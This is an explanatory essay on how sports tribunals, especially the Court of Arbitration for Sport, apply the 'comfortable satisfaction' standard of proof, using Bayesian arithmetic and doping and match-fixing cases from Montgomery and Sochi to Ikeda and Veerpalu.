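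A recent case shows that the Australian approach allows findings of murder in a civil suit. Ben Roberts-Smith, a former special forces soldier, sued newspapers for defamation after they accused him of war crimes in Afghanistan. To defend themselves, the publishers had to prove the accusations to the civil standard. On appeal, he argued that their evidence was not cogent enough and that the trial judge had neglected the presumption of innocence. In *Roberts-Smith v Fairfax Media Publications Pty Limited (Appeal)* (2025), three Federal Court of Australia judges unanimously rejected these arguments and held that the evidence was "sufficiently cogent" to support findings that he had murdered four men.

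English judges reached a similar position in a child protection case, Re H (1996). Children had accused their stepfather of serious sexual abuse. A criminal court acquitted him, but the local authority still sought to take the children into care. Lord Nicholls said that "the more improbable the event, the stronger must be the evidence" before a court finds it more likely than not (quoted in a later law report on i-law). He denied that this raised the standard of proof, but thought it satisfied the instinct, mentioned in the case summary *Evidence allowed*, that a court should be more sure before finding a serious allegation proved.

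Lord Nicholls's approach does not really satisfy the instinct that courts should be surer of graver findings. A judge who follows it demands more evidence of abuse than of a slap, but only because abuse starts out less probable. The judge can still make either finding when just over 50 per cent sure of it. Requiring more certainty for the graver finding would mean raising the standard, which Lord Nicholls said he was not doing.

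Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known illustration in 2001, when he said it would take more cogent evidence to satisfy someone that an animal walking in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. NZ Criminal Law's *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008) takes its title from the remark. The example works well because the extra evidence is needed only because a lioness is less likely to be there, not because of the consequences of the finding.

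Some judges kept treating the standard as flexible, and in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, tried to stop them in Re B. According to a summary by 4PB, a set of barristers' chambers, a girl's stepfather was accused of sexually abusing her, and the judge could not decide whether it had happened. The Lords dismissed an appeal by the children's guardian. The summary *In re B (Children)* quotes Lord Hoffmann as saying that the time had come to say "once and for all" that there is only one civil standard. Lady Hale added that it stays the same however serious the allegation or the consequences of a finding.

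Lord Hoffmann also explained how the confusion had arisen, in a passage reposted by Stop Injustice Now (2008). Some courts had called a case civil but applied something like the criminal standard because so much was at stake. Others had only observed that it takes strong evidence to prove an improbable event. In the remaining cases, he said, judges "are simply confused" about which of the two they are doing. He noted that in a 1951 divorce appeal, the court held both that the criminal standard did not apply to allegations of cruelty and that a party had to prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

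In another case on the same day, the Lords described the civil standard as "finite and unvarying". According to LCCSA's *In the Matter of D (2008)* (2008), they accepted that in some contexts a court may have to look at the facts "more critically or more anxiously" before it is satisfied.

In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that an inquest can reach a conclusion of suicide on the balance of probabilities, as Jones (2020) reports in *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire*. Lord Kerr dissented, and 12KBW's *R (on the application of Maughan)* explains that he saw nothing incongruous in requiring more proof for an especially serious conclusion. The dead cannot be punished, so his view shows that a judge may want a higher standard because of what a finding says about a person, not only because of a penalty.

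These judgments do not bind CAS, and part of their reasoning cannot apply there, because the English judges were defending a system with two standards of proof and refused to create an intermediate standard like comfortable satisfaction. But their distinction between an improbable allegation and a demanding standard does not depend on how many standards a legal system has.

### What improbability does to the evidence

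Odds are another way of writing a probability. If the panel thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Marta's coach injected his squad, the odds are 4 to 1, or 4, because the allegation is four times as likely to be true as false. The likelihood ratio measures how cogent the evidence is. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the allegation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the allegation is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

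Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the allegation was before the panel considered the evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely it is afterwards. Suppose comfortable satisfaction means 80 per cent, so the posterior odds must reach 4 to 1. If the allegation starts at 50 per cent, its prior odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough. If it starts at 10 per cent, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio must be at least 36, because 36 divided by 9 is 4. If it starts at 1 per cent, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio must be at least 396.

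The standard requires 80 per cent certainty in every case, but the evidence has to be 99 times as strong in the last case as in the first. Lord Nicholls and the Neat Holdings judges were describing this effect.

The table adds two other standards for comparison. It gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach.

| Probability before the evidence | To pass 50 per cent | To reach 80 per cent | To reach 95 per cent |
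|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | More than 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 10 per cent | More than 9 | 36 | 171 |
| 1 per cent | More than 99 | 396 | 1,881 |

Moving down a column makes the allegation less probable, while moving across a row raises the standard. Both changes increase the evidence required, so lawyers easily confuse the two. An arbitrator who writes that the charge was grave and needed very cogent evidence could be treating the allegation as less probable or applying a higher standard.

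Equally strong evidence can leave a panel with different levels of certainty, however. Suppose a panel requires evidence that is 36 times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. If the allegation started at 10 per cent, the panel ends up 80 per cent sure, and about one such finding in five will be wrong. If it started at 50 per cent, the panel ends up about 97 per cent sure, and only one in 37 will be wrong. The panel has applied a much higher standard in the second case, even if it describes the evidence it required in the same words.

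The arithmetic also helps explain what it means to look at evidence "more anxiously". A laboratory test that wrongly implicates an innocent athlete once in 1,000 times and never misses a guilty one has a ratio of 1,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that somebody confused the athlete's bottle with one that really was positive, an innocent athlete would test positive about 21 times in 1,000, and the ratio would drop to about 48.

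If the allegation was 50 per cent likely to be true before the panel saw the evidence, the possibility of a mix-up hardly matters, because the panel would still be about 98 per cent sure. If the allegation was only 1 per cent likely, the panel would be only about 32 per cent sure. To reach 80 per cent, it would have to reduce the chance of a mix-up to roughly one in 650. A panel can therefore have good reason to check the paperwork more closely when an allegation is improbable, without raising its standard of proof.

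### Is a serious allegation less likely to be true?

The calculation depends on the allegation being improbable, but the Code mentions only its seriousness. Lady Hale pointed out in Re B that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". She said that murder is rare but not at all improbable if someone finds a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby, and that drug abuse is both seriously harmful and common.

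She also returned to Lord Hoffmann's example of the lioness. An animal on a lawn where people walk their dogs is probably a dog, but if it is next to the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open, it may well be a lion.

Head of Legal, a law blog, welcomed the decision and called the temptation to require more proof of apparently incredible allegations "actually a dangerous one". The danger is clearest in child abuse cases, where a court that starts by assuming parents hardly ever abuse their children may disbelieve a child who is telling the truth. Lord Hoffmann accepted that assumption as a starting point, since most parents do not abuse their children, but he said that other evidence about the family may quickly dispel it.

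In sport, too, a more serious allegation is not always less likely to be true. Taking part in an organised doping scheme is more serious than taking a pill alone, and in most countries it must also be less common. But the Lipkin panel accepted that Russia had run such a scheme and that the Moscow laboratory had falsified results to protect athletes. The scheme was the gravest feature of the case, but it also made the allegation of a hidden positive test from Moscow more believable.

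Panels also have to decide whose behaviour the starting probability should reflect. Neat Holdings refers to what members of society ordinarily do, which is not really a statistical estimate. Suppose a survey showed that 30 per cent of the competitors in Marta's event were doping. A statistician might use that figure as the starting probability in Marta's case. With a standard of 80 per cent, the evidence would then need a likelihood ratio of only about 9, compared with 396 for a rower in an event where 1 per cent dope. Marta could therefore lose her career because of her rivals' doping, on evidence that would clear the other rower.

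Many people would find that unfair, even though the statistician would be right about how often the panel makes mistakes. The "conventional perception" in Neat Holdings avoids the problem by giving everyone the benefit of the same assumption. But the assumption may be false in a particular sport, and a panel that uses it there will be more cautious than the stated standard requires and will clear more guilty athletes.

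### What the consequences change

The Lipkin panel's other reason was that serious allegations have worse consequences. Those consequences are a reason for care, but they cannot make an allegation less likely to be true. Whether the coach injected the teenagers last year does not depend on whether he now faces a warning or a lifetime ban.

What consequences can change is how sure the panel ought to be. Let *p* be the probability that the coach did it. If the panel finds against him, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that he is innocent, so the expected cost of the decision is 1 − *p* times the cost of a wrongful finding. If the panel clears him, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed violation. Finding against him is the less costly choice once *p* is above this level:

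*p** = cost of a wrongful finding / (cost of a wrongful finding + cost of a missed violation)

If a wrongful finding and a missed violation are equally bad, *p** is 50 per cent, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a wrongful finding is four times as bad, *p** is 4 divided by 5, or 80 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, *p** is 90 per cent. Where the bar should be therefore depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. The formula does not include the prior probability, so how common doping is affects only the evidence a panel needs to reach the bar.

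The bar can also fall well below 50 per cent. In Re H, Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave the example of air raid warnings. A missed raid may kill people, whereas a false alarm sends them to the shelters unnecessarily. If a missed raid is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, people should take shelter when the chance of a raid is 1 per cent. The majority refused to decide child protection cases that way and required proof of past facts before a court could predict future harm. Lord Hoffmann later conceded there was "no conceptual reason" for rejecting the comparison, though the House had decided it was inappropriate under the Children Act.

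Supporters of a sliding standard can use the formula too. A lifetime ban does more harm to an innocent person than a warning, which raises the bar for a finding. If the harm from a wrongful finding doubles from four units to eight and the harm from a missed violation stays at one, *p** increases from 80 to about 89 per cent.

But a missed violation may also do more harm, because a guilty coach who is cleared goes back to the teenagers. If that is twice as bad as a missed violation was before, the two errors are weighted eight and two, and the bar returns to 80 per cent. If it is three times as bad, the bar falls to about 73 per cent, and the panel should need less certainty about the coach than about Marta. Lady Hale made a version of this point in Re B when she said that the consequences were serious either way. A court may break up a family if it wrongly finds abuse, or send a child back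 to an abuser if it wrongly finds none.

A more serious charge justifies a higher bar only if the harm from a wrongful finding grows faster with seriousness than the harm from a missed violation. That is plausible when an athlete faces a long ban for something that mainly harmed her own body, but much less plausible when someone is accused of giving drugs to children or corrupting a laboratory. The Code asks arbitrators to consider the seriousness of the allegation, but on this reasoning they would do better to compare the harm each mistake would cause.

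### Can a fixed standard take account of consequences?

The Lipkin panel said that the standard stays the same and that worse consequences call for more cogent evidence. These claims conflict when two allegations are equally probable at the outset. Suppose each starts at 50 per cent, and one carries a short ban and the other a ban for life. If the panel accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for the short ban but requires 9 for the lifetime ban, it will be 80 per cent sure when it imposes the first and 90 per cent sure when it imposes the second. The panel has therefore raised the standard of proof as well as the evidence required.

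Defenders of a fixed standard could reply that it already accounts for the consequences of a finding. WADA put comfortable satisfaction above the ordinary civil standard because doping findings can ruin people, and raising it again for the same reason would count the harm twice. This argument works for a typical case, but the Code applies the same standard to violations that may end in a reprimand and to violations that end in a lifetime ban, and no single threshold can reflect how much harm an error would do in both.

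They could also say that consequences affect how hard a panel should work before it decides. When a career depends on the answer, the panel might call another witness or have a second laboratory look at the data. This seems right, and it fits the English remark about anxious scrutiny. But when there is nothing left to check, the panel still needs to know whether 80 per cent is enough.

A column in the New Law Journal once suggested that a judge might privately imagine the civil standard as a range from 51 to perhaps 90 per cent, and require 70 to 80 per cent when someone alleges fraud or sexual impropriety. The columnist admitted that the device "does not find favour with the courts", but it at least makes explicit that the bar itself is changing. If an arbitrator raises the bar while describing it as fixed, the parties have no way to argue about how far it should rise.

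Some English sports tribunals take a simpler approach. *The standard of proof in sports disciplinary cases* (Shurey, 2023) quotes an Appeal Board that applied the ordinary balance of probabilities. The board warned against thinking that a serious allegation raises the standard or necessarily calls for evidence of "some particular cogency". The tribunal can then ask how likely the allegation is on the facts before it, and consider seriousness only if it affects that likelihood. This position is consistent, but a doping panel would struggle to adopt it because Article 3.1 expressly requires the panel to bear the seriousness of the allegation in mind.

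## How have panels applied the standard to indirect evidence?

Suppose no laboratory finds a steroid in Marta's urine, but a former teammate says Marta told her she had used one. The anti-doping organisation can still charge Marta, because the rules allow it to prove a violation by any reliable means. Its task is harder than it would be with a positive test, because it has to prove that she used the drug, not just that her sample contained it.

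In *An Overview of Non-Analytical Positive & Circumstantial Evidence Cases in Sports*, the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren (2006) complained that panels had settled how sure they needed to be but not what the organisation bringing the case had to prove. The evidence must at least show that somebody doped or tampered with a sample and connect the accused athlete to that act. Several charges have failed because the connection was missing.

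### Montgomery and the witness

Tim Montgomery once held the world record for the 100 metres and had never failed a drug test. In September 2003 federal agents searched BALCO, a California company that supplied athletes with drugs that routine tests could barely detect. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) then accused Montgomery of systematic doping since February 2000. It also brought a matching case against another sprinter, Chryste Gaines.

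The parties first disputed which standard of proof applied. Until March 2004, the athletics federation's rules required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The federation then adopted the Code, and with it the comfortable satisfaction standard. Montgomery and Gaines argued that the alleged doping took place under the old rules, and that the standard could not be changed retroactively. USADA replied that the new rules excluded only cases already pending on 1 March 2004, so they could govern charges brought later.

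The CAS arbitrators did not choose between the two standards because they saw no practical difference for charges this serious. They reasoned that a civil case about someone's character, reputation and career can matter as much as a criminal case about liberty. According to the panel, the lawyers on both sides agreed that comfortable satisfaction would require an extremely high level of proof here. Treating the standards as equivalent let the arbitrators avoid a hard question about retroactivity, but it would not help a panel whose evidence met one standard and not the other.

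USADA had documents seized from BALCO, blood and urine tests, statements by BALCO officials, and newspaper reports of secret grand jury testimony, but the arbitrators based their decision on the testimony of Kelli White, a sprinter who had faced a BALCO doping charge herself. She said Montgomery and Gaines had each talked to her about "the Clear", one of the company's drugs, and the panel inferred from the conversations that both had used it and had admitted this to her. The arbitrators found her honest and intelligent. McLaren reports that they called her testimony sufficient on its own, so they did not decide what the rest of the evidence proved. In December 2005 they banned both sprinters for two years, and Montgomery lost his world record.

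An admission is strong evidence if the witness is reliable, because a clean athlete has little reason to tell a colleague that they use a banned drug. Frederick Briginshaw also relied on confessions that other people said they had heard, and he lost, but his wife and the bank clerk had both denied the adultery on oath. Montgomery and Gaines chose not to testify, and their lawyers did not damage White's account in cross-examination. The panel said it could have counted their silence against them but did not need to.

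### Emails, syringes and somebody else's urine

In another BALCO case, indirect evidence met even the criminal standard. American arbitrators judged the sprinter Michelle Collins under the old athletics rules, which required USADA to prove doping beyond a reasonable doubt. USADA had emails in which she admitted to BALCO's president that she had used banned substances without failing a test, and a series of blood and urine results that together showed a pattern of doping. The panel said that none of this evidence would have been enough by itself, but it found the charge proved and banned her for eight years. USADA reduced the ban to four years when she dropped her appeal.

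The case against the Australian cyclist Mark French failed, though it too looked strong. The evidence included a bucket of used syringes and needles found in a room he had recently vacated at an athletics complex. Some of the needles contained traces of equine growth hormone. French also admitted using a supplement called Testicomp, whose label listed a banned type of steroid.

CAS cleared French in 2005. Nobody had seen him use the contents of the bucket, and he had consistently denied doing so. The authorities could not say who had handled the bucket, who had access to it or how they had stored it, so one item could have contaminated another. The panel also refused to treat the Testicomp label as proof of what was in the bottle. French may have done what the authorities alleged, but the syringes proved only that someone had injected a substance, not who had done it or what the substance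 was.

Galabin Boevski, a Bulgarian weightlifter, lost his case on evidence that left more unexplained. In 2004 a laboratory found that urine samples from three Bulgarian lifters were identical, and DNA tests showed that the urine came from none of them. Nobody could explain how the samples had been switched. The lifters had given them in a crowded apartment where officials did not watch them constantly, and a doping control officer had seen Boevski urinate but had not checked him for a hidden device. Boevski said he was the victim of a conspiracy and that someone had tampered with the bottles after he sealed them. The panel found no evidence of this and did not believe anyone could have opened the bottles without leaving a trace.

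The panel in Boevski's case was comfortably satisfied that he had switched the urine himself or agreed to the switch, because he had a motive and an opportunity. The weightlifting rules set no standard of proof, so the panel took one from Swiss law, which allows a tribunal to find a fact if it has no serious doubts or if the remaining doubts "appear to be light". The panel considered this standard close to comfortable satisfaction.

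Boevski's panel did not know how he had switched his sample, but the DNA tests ruled out an innocent sample, and few people other than the lifters stood to gain from the switch. French's panel could easily imagine how he might have done what he was accused of, but a former occupant of his room, a visitor or careless handling could account for much of the evidence.

### Savinova's recorded conversations

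Mariya Savinova of Russia won the 800 metres at the London Olympics in 2012. Her teammate Yuliya Stepanova secretly recorded her talking about her use of oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid, and the German broadcaster ARD showed some of the footage in December 2014. The athletics federation charged Savinova with using banned drugs over several years. CAS heard the case directly because the federation had suspended its Russian member.

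The evidence included the recordings and the history of her blood values. In February 2017 CAS found that she had doped from July 2010 to August 2013. It banned her for four years and cancelled her results from that period, so she lost her Olympic gold medal.

Like Montgomery, Savinova had talked to a colleague, but her conversation was recorded. A recording removes some of the risk that a witness invents or misremembers what was said, though a listener can still misunderstand a joke or a boast. Savinova's blood values did not depend on Stepanova's honesty or on anyone's interpretation of the conversation. Two sources that could not have made the same mistake are much stronger evidence than two witnesses who heard the same rumour.

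### One scheme and thirty-nine athletes

In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, described how Russia had hidden doping by its athletes at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He said he had mixed three steroids with alcohol to make a drink known as the Duchess cocktail. The athletes who took it had supplied clean urine months before the Games. At night, security agents opened their supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles, and laboratory staff replaced the urine with the clean supply. They sometimes added salt to the clean urine to match the density recorded when the athlete gave the sample.

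The IOC disqualified dozens of Russian athletes from the Sochi Games and banned them from the Olympics for life. On 1 February 2018, CAS decided 39 of their appeals. It cleared 28 athletes. It confirmed the violations of the other 11 but replaced their lifetime bans with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang.

Alexander Legkov, who had won the 50-kilometre cross-country ski race, was among the 28. Rodchenkov had put him on a list of athletes due to receive the cocktail, and investigators had found marks on his sample bottles that suggested someone had forced them open. The arbitrators were not comfortably satisfied that Legkov himself had taken the drugs or knowingly supplied clean urine, because the list showed what Rodchenkov and others had planned for him and the marks showed, at most, that someone had opened his bottles when he was not there.

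The bobsledder Alexander Zubkov, who had won two gold medals, was one of the 11. His samples contained more salt than a human body can naturally put into urine, so somebody had tampered with them. The scheme also needed clean urine from Zubkov himself, because another person's DNA would have exposed it, and he could hardly have supplied that urine without knowing that something was going on. The arbitrators found that he had taken part. A Moscow court later refused to recognise the award in Russia.

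CAS emphasised that its task was to judge 39 individuals, not to decide whether Russia had run a scheme. Many people found the results hard to accept, since the IOC had presented much the same account of Sochi in every case. But proof of a scheme does not show which athletes took part. Suppose the evidence had convinced a panel that 85 per cent of the athletes on Rodchenkov's list had taken the cocktail, and the panel knew nothing else about any of them. If it treated 80 per cent as comfortable satisfaction, it could convict everyone on the list, knowing that about one in seven was innocent. The arbitrators avoided this by requiring evidence about each athlete's own conduct.

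Some guilty athletes probably went unpunished as a result. CAS secretary general Matthieu Reeb said that the decisions did not declare the 28 innocent. The IOC had failed to prove its case against them, and at Sochi it may have had no way to do so, because a competent conspiracy leaves little evidence about its individual members.

### Four rowers and a hidden database

The Moscow laboratory also kept a database of test results, which WADA obtained during its investigations. Sports bodies have used it to bring cases about individual samples years later. *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*, published by the International Testing Agency on 27 November 2026, reports the result of one such case. CAS's Anti-Doping Division, which decides cases at first instance, had found that April that Vladislav Ryabtsev, Denis Kleshnev, Vyacheslav Mikhaylevskiy and Sergej Fedorovtsev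 used banned drugs in 2014.

The agency, which handled the case for World Rowing, relied on the laboratory's data and on McLaren's reports. The evidence established that samples from 18 June and 18 July 2014 contained trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone, the three steroids Rodchenkov said he had put in the Duchess cocktail. The agency charged the men with using the drugs. The decision came exactly five years after the agency notified them.

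Ryabtsev, Kleshnev and Mikhaylevskiy received bans of two years and three months, but the bans ran from the date of notification and had already ended, in July 2023. Fedorovtsev received no ban. All four lost their results from the summer of 2014 to the end of 2015, and they could still appeal.

The evidence against the rowers was stronger than the evidence against Legkov in one respect, because it concerned what was in their own urine. It was weaker than an ordinary positive test because it came from a laboratory that had falsified results. But the way the results were falsified helps the prosecution, because staff who were hiding positive tests had much less reason to invent a steroid finding than to delete one.

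### Ikeda's blood

Koki Ikeda, a Japanese race walker, won silver in the 20 kilometres at the Tokyo Olympics. World Athletics accused him of removing some of his own blood in 2023 and putting it back before that year's world championships. Extra red blood cells carry more oxygen to the muscles. No test had directly detected a transfusion, and the evidence was his Athlete Biological Passport, a record of his blood values over time.

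The passport follows haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells. After losing blood, an athlete has less haemoglobin, and the bone marrow releases more young cells to make up for it. An athlete who puts blood back has more haemoglobin than the body needs, and the marrow slows down. The "OFF score" combines the two values:

OFF score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

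A statistical model starts from the values of a large population of athletes who do not dope and adjusts the expected range to each athlete as results come in. It sets the limits so that about one clean result in 100 falls outside them (99 per cent specificity). World Athletics took 31 samples from Ikeda between February 2019 and February 2024. If the results were independent, a clean athlete tested 31 times would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one abnormal value on a given marker. For this reason, an abnormal value only starts a review. Three experts must examine the whole record, consider the athlete's explanation, and agree unanimously that doping is "highly likely" before the organisation brings a charge.

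The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* (2025) reports blood values for Ikeda that were far outside the normal range. Sample 25, taken on 20 June 2023, showed that his haemoglobin had dropped from 145 to 110 grams per litre and that young cells made up 4.38 per cent of his red cells. That gives an OFF score of −15.6, which the experts called extremely rare among athletes. Two months later, around the championships in Budapest, his haemoglobin had risen to 157 and the share of young cells was falling. By mid-September it was down to 0.74 per cent.

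The experts saw "a straightforward doping scenario". They thought Ikeda had probably removed two or three bags of blood before the June test, let his body make more, and put the stored blood back in August. He had declared no blood loss on the form that accompanies a passport sample.

Ikeda blamed a combination of causes. A doctor had prescribed him an anti-inflammatory drug for a knee injury, and he said that the drug and the stress of the injury had caused bleeding in his stomach or intestines. He also said that hard training had destroyed some of his red cells, partly through the impact of his feet on the ground, and that he was genetically vulnerable to this. He argued that the August values showed his body recovering, and that removing, freezing and returning so much blood would have been impractical.

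In *World Athletics v Koki Ikeda* (Sport Resolutions, 2025), a three-member tribunal heard the case over three days in February 2025, with 2,655 pages of documents. It had to decide whether it was comfortably satisfied that Ikeda had used a banned substance or method, a question it called "beguilingly straightforward". It decided that he had, and he received a four-year ban and lost his results from June 2023 to November 2024.

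CAS annulled the ban on 23 October 2026, holding that World Athletics had not proved the charge. According to *Marchador japonês consegue anular suspensão por doping junto ao CAS* (Silva, 2026), the panel accepted that several of the measurements were abnormal, but it had more facts than the tribunal and found a plausible explanation that did not involve doping.

The 30-page award gave more detail, which *Koki Ikeda y el TAS* (Serrano, 2026) quotes in Spanish. The panel found that Ikeda had established that, before sample 25, he had bled internally, exercise had destroyed red cells, and exercise had shifted the volume of his plasma, the liquid part of the blood. More plasma dilutes the haemoglobin, so its concentration falls even if the body has lost none. Several experts confirmed that the three factors together could explain the June values. World Athletics had criticised their reports,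 but the panel thought this did not make the explanation implausible. It also noted that Ikeda had kept training between April and June, though he was tired, which it considered consistent with losing blood gradually rather than removing a large amount at once.

Ikeda's employer, the chemical company Asahi Kasei, said CAS had judged that he did not break the rules, according to a statement quoted in デイリースポーツ's *競歩・池田向希のドーピング違反による４年間資格停止処分取り消し* (2026). That is a stronger claim than "not proved". A finding that an explanation is plausible supports the acquittal but does not establish that he followed the rules.

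### What does a plausible alternative do to comfortable satisfaction?

The panel treated Ikeda's three facts as established but his explanation of the blood values only as plausible. That was enough because he was denying the violation itself and did not have the burden of proof. He only had to leave the panel less than comfortably satisfied that he had doped. Contador, however, had to prove that the steak was the source of his clenbuterol, and he failed even though the steak was a possible source.

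If comfortable satisfaction means 80 per cent, an innocent explanation defeats the charge once its probability passes 20 per cent. A panel that saw a 30 per cent chance that Ikeda was innocent would be right to clear him at that threshold, but it would have to find against him on the balance of probabilities, because doping would still be more than twice as likely.

A merely possible innocent explanation should not be enough for an acquittal. In the case of the Irish swimmer with whisky in her sample, a CAS panel held that the organisation does not have to eliminate every possibility other than the athlete's guilt. If the innocent explanation has a 5 per cent chance of being true, a panel that requires an 80 per cent probability of guilt should still find the violation proved. An arbitrator may call an explanation "plausible" because it breaks no law of physiology or because it has a serious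 chance of being true, but only the second meaning justifies an acquittal under Article 3.1. If the first were sufficient, organisations would in effect have to prove blood doping beyond reasonable doubt, or perhaps to an even higher standard.

The Ikeda award makes more sense on the second reading. The panel found that this race walker had bled internally at about the right time, not just that race walkers can, and that several experts thought the bleeding could produce such values in combination with the other factors.

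His proof of the bleeding also weakened the passport evidence. Suppose half of the athletes who remove and return blood produce a pattern like Ikeda's, and only one in 10,000 healthy, clean athletes does. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, and a panel that began with a 1 per cent probability of doping would end up about 98 per cent sure. Now suppose the pattern appears in one in 20 clean athletes who have recently bled internally and trained hard. For an athlete who has proved that condition, the ratio is only 10. The same panel would end up about 9 per cent sure, while a panel that began at 50 per cent would still be about 91 per cent sure and should convict.

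These figures are invented, and good ones for race walkers with stomach bleeding probably don't exist. They show how the experts in a passport case can be right about how rare the values are and still be wrong about the athlete. The experts in Ikeda's case had concluded that doping was highly likely "in the absence of an appropriate explanation", so their argument depended on excluding other causes. Once the panel believed that one of those causes was present, World Athletics needed to show that that cause could not explain the values, or to find other evidence, such as a witness or equipment for storing blood.

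Other athletes have offered explanations without success. In April 2026, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2026) upheld a passport violation by the Kenyan distance runner Rhonex Kipruto, although it cut his ban from six years to five. The Eastleigh Voice's *CAS releases full arbitral award detailing Rhonex Kipruto’s doping violation* reports that experts rejected alcohol, infection, altitude and training as causes of his blood values. Ikeda had medical evidence that he had suffered from conditions that can affect blood, but he still lost before the first tribunal and won only on appeal. The main difference seems to have been that he could produce more evidence by the time of the appeal.

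### Match-fixing without a written standard

No laboratory test can detect match-fixing, so almost every case depends on witnesses, messages, money and betting patterns. Many sports also had no rule on how much proof they required, so CAS applied the standard used in doping cases, comfortable satisfaction.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) applied the standard in the case of FK Pobeda, a Macedonian football club. The European football federation, UEFA, concluded that people at the club had fixed a 2004 Champions League qualifying match to profit from bets on it. UEFA banned the club for eight years, and banned its president, Aleksandar Zabrcanec, and its former captain, Nikolce Zdraveski, for life. UEFA's rules did not state a standard of proof. In 2010 the CAS panel decided to treat match-fixing like doping and required proof to its comfortable satisfaction.

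The panel pointed to the importance of fighting corruption in sport and to the limited powers of sports investigators, who cannot tap telephones or search houses as the police can. Both are reasons not to adopt the criminal standard. The second needs care, because weak investigative powers limit the evidence without making the accused more likely to be guilty. A panel that lowered its standard to make up for missing evidence would convict more innocent people as well as more guilty ones.

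In Pobeda, the panel found that the match had been fixed and upheld the sanctions against the club and its president, but it lifted the captain's lifetime ban because it was not satisfied that he had been involved. As in the cases of the Sochi skiers and bobsledders, proof of a scheme was not enough to prove that every person accused had taken part.

### The lower standard in tennis

Tennis has a written standard that is lower than comfortable satisfaction. Its anti-corruption rules require a "preponderance of the evidence", the American term for the balance of probabilities. In 2011 the sport's authorities used these rules to ban two players for life. Daniel Köllerer of Austria had tried to persuade other players to fix matches, and David Savic of Serbia had made a similar approach to another player.

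Both men appealed to CAS and disputed both the standard of proof and the evidence. In Köllerer's case, the panel held that no universal minimum standard exists for match-fixing. Comfortable satisfaction applies when a sport's rules don't set a standard, but a sport may choose another one, and its players accept that choice when they agree to the rules. The panel therefore asked whether Köllerer had more likely than not made the approaches, and decided that he had, relying largely on the players who said he had approached them. In 2012, CAS upheld both lifetime bans but cancelled the $100,000 fines.

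The rulings follow from the idea that sports law rests on private agreement, but they are harder to defend as policy. Jannik Sinner could lose a doping case only if the tribunal was comfortably satisfied that he had broken the rules. If the same agency accused him of fixing a match, it could end his career on evidence that made his guilt only slightly more likely than his innocence. The usual ban for a first steroid offence is four years, while Köllerer and Savic were banned for life for match-fixing.

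Tennis authorities could answer that match-fixing does more damage than doping, since spectators who doubt that the players are trying have little reason to watch. Under the formula that weighs the harm from each kind of error, that is a valid argument for a lower threshold, but a lifetime ban also makes a wrongful finding much more harmful. To justify a threshold of just over 50 per cent, the authorities would have to believe that clearing a guilty player does about as much harm as banning an innocent one for life. The difficulty of catching match-fixers does not change that comparison.

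## Must the scientific limit itself be proved, as well as the breach of it?

If a laboratory finds a synthetic steroid in Marta's urine, the amount usually does not matter, because her body could not have made it. Growth hormone is harder to judge because everyone produces it naturally, so someone has to set a limit. Suppose the limit is 1.7 and Marta's result is 2.0. The case against her depends on three claims: that the laboratory measured her sample correctly, that clean athletes practically never exceed 1.7, and that sport is right to ban people who do.

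Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. An accurate measurement proves little if nobody has tested enough clean athletes to know how high their results go, and tests of AI models have the same problem. A limit that perfectly separated users of a drug from everyone else would still be a bad rule if the drug neither helped nor harmed athletes.

The Code presumes that an accredited laboratory measured correctly unless the athlete proves a departure from the laboratory rules. In 2013, a CAS panel held that the anti-doping organisation had to prove the scientific limit itself to comfortable satisfaction. The organisation could not, so the panel cleared the athlete, an Olympic champion.

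### Andrus Veerpalu's blood test

Andrus Veerpalu is an Estonian cross-country skier who won two Olympic gold medals. In January 2011 a doping control officer took his blood in Otepää, and a laboratory in Cologne reported that he had used growth hormone. The International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years, and he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, the resulting award, examines the growth hormone test in detail.

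The pituitary gland releases growth hormone in about ten pulses a day, and the level in the blood may be 500 times higher during a pulse than between pulses. Measuring the total is therefore useless. But natural growth hormone is a mixture of several molecular forms in fairly constant proportions, while the manufactured drug contains only one of them, the 22-kilodalton form. Injecting the drug raises the share of that form. The test measures it against a range of natural forms:

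ratio = concentration of the 22-kilodalton form / concentration of a range of natural forms

The laboratory uses two kits with different antibodies. For a man in 2011, the decision limit was 1.81 on kit 1 and 1.68 on kit 2, and the A and B samples each had to exceed both limits. All four of Veerpalu's readings exceeded the limits. The lowest was 2.00, from the B sample on kit 2.

### Where the limits came from

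WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed, a specificity of 99.99 per cent. The direct method would be to test far more than 10,000 clean athletes and look at the highest results. WADA instead collected samples from 300 athletes in 2009, fitted a curve to their ratios, and used the curve to estimate how high the rarest natural values would be.

Some samples contained too little hormone to use. African athletes tended to have higher ratios than white athletes, so WADA could not fit one curve to both groups. It cautiously applied the higher limits to everyone, but the men's limits therefore came from only 45 samples for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

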